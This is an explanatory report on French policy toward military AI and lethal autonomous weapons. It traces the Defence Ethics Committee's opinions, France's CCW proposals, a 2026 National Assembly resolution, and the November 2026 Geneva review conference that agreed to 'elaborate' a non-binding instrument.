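The Committee's January 2025 opinion covers military AI in general, including the decision-support software that the 2021 opinion left out. In the English version, its fifth principle states that research into AI for offensive and defensive use "must be conducted in a fully responsible manner", which imposes a duty on researchers. The French original, the French Ministry of the Armed Forces' *Avis sur l'usage des technologies d'intelligence artificielle par les forces armées*, is more permissive. Its wording, "doivent pouvoir être conduites en toute responsabilité", means that researchers must be *able* to carry out such research responsibly, which mainly protects their freedom to work.

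The explanation that follows favours the French reading. The Committee wrote that research programmes must remain open "without stipulating any prohibitions", because France needs to know what an enemy could use, even if ethical reasons prevented French forces from using it. It still asked for ethical reflection on where the results might lead, but the principle no longer includes the "strict ethical and legal framework" that the Committee demanded for research in 2021.

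This makes the status of a SALA prototype even less certain. The Committee presented the new opinion as a continuation of the old one and warned against confusing military AI with autonomous weapons, so its opposition to manufacturing SALA presumably still applies. But a laboratory could cite the 2025 text to justify building a prototype for study.

On other points, the French Ministry of the Armed Forces text is more demanding than its predecessor. The Committee now recommends a full legal review whenever the forces develop AI or integrate it into any system they use, particularly for identification, classification or opening fire. That would cover a program that proposes targets to an officer. People must still decide whether to accept a risk and be free to disagree with the machine. The Committee also wanted the ministry to define the responsibilities of everyone involved, including programmers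 and the people who label training data.

Another guideline would let commanders raise or lower a weapon's level of automation to suit the circumstances. The Committee was thinking of high-intensity combat and attacks by many weapons at once. The guideline is sensible, but it makes testing harder, because a weapon can behave differently at each setting. Reviewers would have to examine the most autonomous setting even if commanders expect to use it rarely.

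### Can the checks keep up?

The Committee designed its 2021 guidelines largely around the stages of a traditional weapons programme, which starts with a written requirement, but innovation projects often do not start that way. The Ministère des Armées acknowledged in 2023 that, in emerging fields, the statement of need cannot entirely come before the technology. Some of AID's acceleration projects also meet needs too small to justify a weapons programme. If nobody writes a formal requirement, it is not clear when the risk analysis should begin. The Committee anticipated part of this problem. It wanted the analysis to cover off-the-shelf equipment and suggested also considering the ethical risks during experiments.

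These projects can move quickly. AID supported a trial of an anti-drone laser in 2020 and 2021, the ministry ordered a first operational demonstrator in mid-2022, and it planned to deploy a laser in 2024. The ministry has since tried to go faster:

- It set aside money to buy first batches of successful innovations.
- A 2021 decree made it easier to buy trials and small series without competition.
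- A 2023 order lets the forces authorise the least dangerous drone flights themselves, within a framework set by the DGA.

These changes concern budgets, competition and flight safety. None of them suspends Article 36, so buying a new weapon in a rush without a legal review would still breach France's treaty obligation. Speed is more likely to mean that fewer people outside the project examine the weapon before soldiers use it, and that they have less time to do so.

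Software updates are a more difficult case. An update that lets a remotely operated munition recognise targets clearly changes the weapon's functions, so French procedure calls for a new review. If engineers only retrain existing recognition software on new images, the function is the same on paper, but the munition may make different mistakes. A new review is then required if someone judges that the change could undermine the earlier legal opinion, and they may not know that until they have tested it.

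The seventh principle of the 2025 opinion addresses this better than the 2021 text. It limits each AI system to defined uses for which engineers have tested it, and engineers should repeat the tests when the system or its uses change. Testing should be more frequent when the stakes are higher. For a weapon that can strike on its own, engineers ought to test every update that affects targeting before the forces receive it. The Committee did not set such a rule, and the project team, which is usually under pressure to deliver, may be left to decide how often to test.

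## What international rules on autonomous weapons has France supported?

France has sought international rules mainly through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty. Its members, now 128 states, can add protocols on particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. A protocol binds the states that accept it. Members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 but have not adopted a protocol on them. They decide by consensus, so any member can block a text.

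### The 2021 proposal

In September 2021, five months after the Committee gave its opinion, French diplomats presented its distinction in Geneva. France's *Possible consensus recommendations* (2021) separates "fully" autonomous lethal weapons, which correspond to SALA, from "partially" autonomous ones, which correspond to SALIA.

| Class | What states would do |
|---|---|
| Fully autonomous lethal weapons | Commit not to develop, acquire or use them |
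| Partially autonomous lethal weapons | Regulate them through national policies on legal review, testing, safeguards, training, responsibility and human control |
| Remotely operated, automated and non-lethal systems | Nothing new, because the rules would not cover them |

The proposed ban covers more activities than Parly's 2019 promise, which concerned only deployment, but it may cover fewer weapons than the Committee's refusal. France defined a fully autonomous weapon as one that acts "without any form of human supervision or dependence on a command chain". A munition that enlarges its own search area while an officer watches and can abort the strike seems to fall outside that definition, although it appears to meet the Committee's definition of a SALA.

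France also wrote that humans should always "make critical decisions over the use of force". It almost certainly did not mean that a person must approve every strike, because in the same paper it allows commanders to assign engagement to the weapon.

France offered all this as recommendations for states to adopt by consensus and did not ask for a treaty. Each state would have regulated its own partially autonomous weapons without outside inspection.

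### Ready to negotiate "an instrument"

Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden (2022) proposed a common structure for recommendations, which they did not present as a complete package. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, 27 states signed a declaration pledging not to use lethal weapons that operate outside all human control and a responsible chain of command, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 80* (2026), the record of a committee debate. The declaration was a political promise about use, so it was narrower than France's 2021 proposal, which also covered development and acquisition.

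In Geneva, meanwhile, the CCW's expert group (the GGE on LAWS) was drafting elements of a possible agreement. Its 2023 mandate was to do so "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the agreement would be binding. The Dutch chair circulated successive versions of a "rolling text".

In September 2025 Brazil announced on behalf of 42 states that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of this text, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The 42 included France, Germany and 12 other NATO members. Article 36, a British advocacy group, reports in *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* that the United Kingdom did not join. In November Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) submitted a paper to the CCW's annual meeting on behalf of 44 members, again including France. By September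 2026 more than 70 states supported negotiating on this basis.

France had thus moved from recommendations to negotiations, but it is less clear that it had committed itself to binding rules. Pribetich lists France, Belgium, Austria, Germany and Spain among the states that have backed the idea of a binding instrument. But the 42 states spoke only of "an instrument", which can also describe a political document.

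The draft also defines autonomous weapons much more widely than France defines SALA. In the December 2025 version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), members provisionally agreed on a definition that covers any weapon able to identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. The 30-minute munition would qualify, though in French terms it is a SALIA. France can accept this definition if a treaty bans only some of the weapons it covers and regulates the rest. The line between banned and regulated weapons therefore matters most for French forces.

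### The resolution in the National Assembly

On 5 May 2026 Pribetich, his colleagues Anna Pic and Boris Vallaud, and the rest of the Socialist group tabled a resolution in favour of a legally binding treaty and a common European position. The European affairs committee adopted its version on 17 June. In that text, the Assemblée nationale's *Proposition de résolution européenne en faveur d’un traité juridiquement contraignant* (2026), the deputies asked the government to:

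- put the subject on the agenda of the European institutions;
- promote the opening of negotiations at the CCW conference in November 2026, on the basis of the rolling text of May 2025;
- support any initiative in the UN Security Council to ban and regulate lethal autonomous weapons;
- clarify publicly where France stands on autonomy in lethal weapons.

They also called for a conference where like-minded states would declare that they intend to negotiate. The Security Council is unlikely to adopt such rules, since Russia and the United States can veto its resolutions.

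The committee wrote that the expert group's definition does not cover SALIA, but the definition does fit some of them. The deputies presumably wanted to protect SALIA from a ban. However, a treaty whose definition excluded SALIA altogether would not regulate them either.

Pribetich took a different position when the foreign affairs committee examined the text on 15 July. He said a treaty should ban weapons that by their nature cannot comply with international humanitarian law, and should regulate weapons with autonomous functions by requiring "effective" human control. He meant that someone must understand the weapon well enough to notice its errors, have the time and means to intervene, and be able to stop it before it uses lethal force. The Committee's 2021 guideline on regaining control is much less demanding.

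He also opposed an amendment that referred to "appropriate" control, a word he thought too weak. The French government had accepted similar wording in the *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025), in which France and its partners welcomed growing agreement on "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

No group that spoke on 15 July opposed the resolution, but they wanted different things from it. Charlotte Parmentier-Lecocq, of the centre-right Horizons group, accepted strict rules on fully autonomous weapons but not a ban on every weapon with some autonomy, which she said would deprive French forces of important advantages. Her group's support depended on the resolution keeping that balance. Michel Guiniot, of the far-right National Rally, backed the text as a defence of France's existing refusal and regretted only that a European doctrine would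 dilute that refusal.

Members on the left were more worried that human control could be merely nominal. Aurélien Saintoul, of La France insoumise, cited research finding that people sometimes took 20 seconds to approve strikes proposed by Lavender and Gospel, two Israeli targeting programs. He wanted international rules on all military AI. Jean-Louis Roumégas, for the Greens, said French doctrine was still not clear enough, especially where commanders can vary a weapon's degree of automation.

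Vincent Ledoux, from President Macron's party, raised the main strategic difficulty, which is that an ambitious treaty might attract only states that already agree with it and leave them at a disadvantage against the others. Laurent Mazaury, of the centrist LIOT group, answered that the treaties on landmines and chemical weapons had changed how states behave. Pribetich similarly argues in his report that a treaty with enough members can influence industry and military doctrine even in countries that stay out. That seems plausible for companies that sell to many governments, but less so for a state at war that sees an advantage in autonomy.

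The committee adopted several of Saintoul's amendments. One added a reference to the Defence Ethics Committee's 2025 opinion, which he criticised for recommending flexible levels of automation. Another stated that rules on lethal autonomous weapons could lead to talks on automation in all weapons. He was thinking particularly of nuclear weapons. Pribetich updated the proposed basis for negotiations to the rolling text of 5 June 2026.

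Pribetich and the National Rally also tabled identical amendments to add the word "lethal" to the title. Ménaché, Guiniot and colleagues (2026), in *Amendement n° AE17*, argued that the original title might cover equipment for reconnaissance, logistics, jamming and passive defence, which they wanted French and European industry to stay free to develop. Pribetich said that the text should not cover too much. The change matched the French proposal of 2021, which also left out non-lethal systems.

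The committee then adopted the amended resolution. According to Pribetich, everyone who voted supported it, but the official record lists only twelve members as present. The full chamber would debate the text if someone requested it within 15 clear days of its publication. Otherwise, it would be definitively adopted. Either way, it could only advise the government, which conducts the negotiations.

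### The human rights commission asks for a protocol

France's national human rights commission (CNCDH), an independent body that advises the government and Parliament, issued a declaration on 10 November 2026, six days before the CCW's review conference opened. CNCDH (2026) called on France to press CCW members to negotiate an additional protocol on autonomous weapons, and made recommendations on the protocol's content.

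A protocol would bind the states that joined it, whereas France's 2021 recommendations relied largely on national policies. The commission also referred to "autonomous weapon systems" in general, a broader term than SALA and one without the word "lethal", which deputies had added to their resolution in July. The broader term does not necessarily imply a broader ban, since a protocol could prohibit SALA and only regulate SALIA.

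In the 2021 paper, France had given its reasons for separating the two classes. Like the Committee, it thought partially autonomous weapons could bring important military benefits if the safeguards worked. It also wanted rules that balanced military necessity against humanitarian concerns and did not unduly slow technologies with civilian uses. These are reasons to treat the two classes differently, but they do not explain why the rules should not be binding.

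### The review conference of November 2026

The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript (2026). The review conference, which began in Geneva on 16 November, then had to decide what to do with the text drafted over three years.

In October 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) reported that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that an expert group negotiate a protocol during 25 days of meetings in 2027. France did not sponsor the proposal, although it had said a year earlier that it was ready to negotiate.

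Russia and the United States opposed a binding agreement. The United States argued that adversaries would ignore a treaty and gain a free hand, according to *Les USA vont s'opposer à l'adoption d'un traité international juridiquement contraignant* (2026), on the French technology site Developpez. In July, Ledoux had also described Washington as satisfied with existing humanitarian law. On the first morning, Russia objected to the presence of observers, including the European Union, which prevented the conference from adopting its agenda. Delegates had to continue informally.

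A clear majority at first supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed over the week.

| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
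| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", largely to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | An instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

Løvold writes for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, but news agencies confirm the main concession. The conference president, Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, said some countries had rejected "negotiate" and finally accepted "elaborate", according to Le Quotidien's *Un accord vers un possible encadrement international sur les «robots tueurs»* (2026), an AFP report.

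Early on 21 November the members agreed to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons over the next two years, but they did not commit to binding rules (Associated Press, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, ABC News, 2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the decision a "significant achievement" but accepted that people could focus on what it lacked. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots called it a watered-down mandate.

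Thöni said the coming talks would have to settle which weapons humanitarian law allows states to ban and which they could regulate instead. France proposed a similar two-part structure in 2021, but members have not agreed which weapons belong in each class. The International Committee of the Red Cross, for example, wants to ban autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or target people. Its ban would cover a munition sent to find and strike enemy soldiers within a fixed area, but France could accept such a munition as a SALIA.

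The decision also makes it harder for France to keep relying on the CCW. France wrote in 2021 that the rules should come from the convention, and Pribetich values it because the United States, Russia and China all belong to it. Saintoul warned in July that the convention was ideal for states that wanted to bog down the talks, and the outcome of the November conference lends his view some support. In June, deputies proposed a conference of like-minded states, which would avoid the veto. But France would have to accept limits on its own weapons without any assurance that Russia or the United States would do the same.
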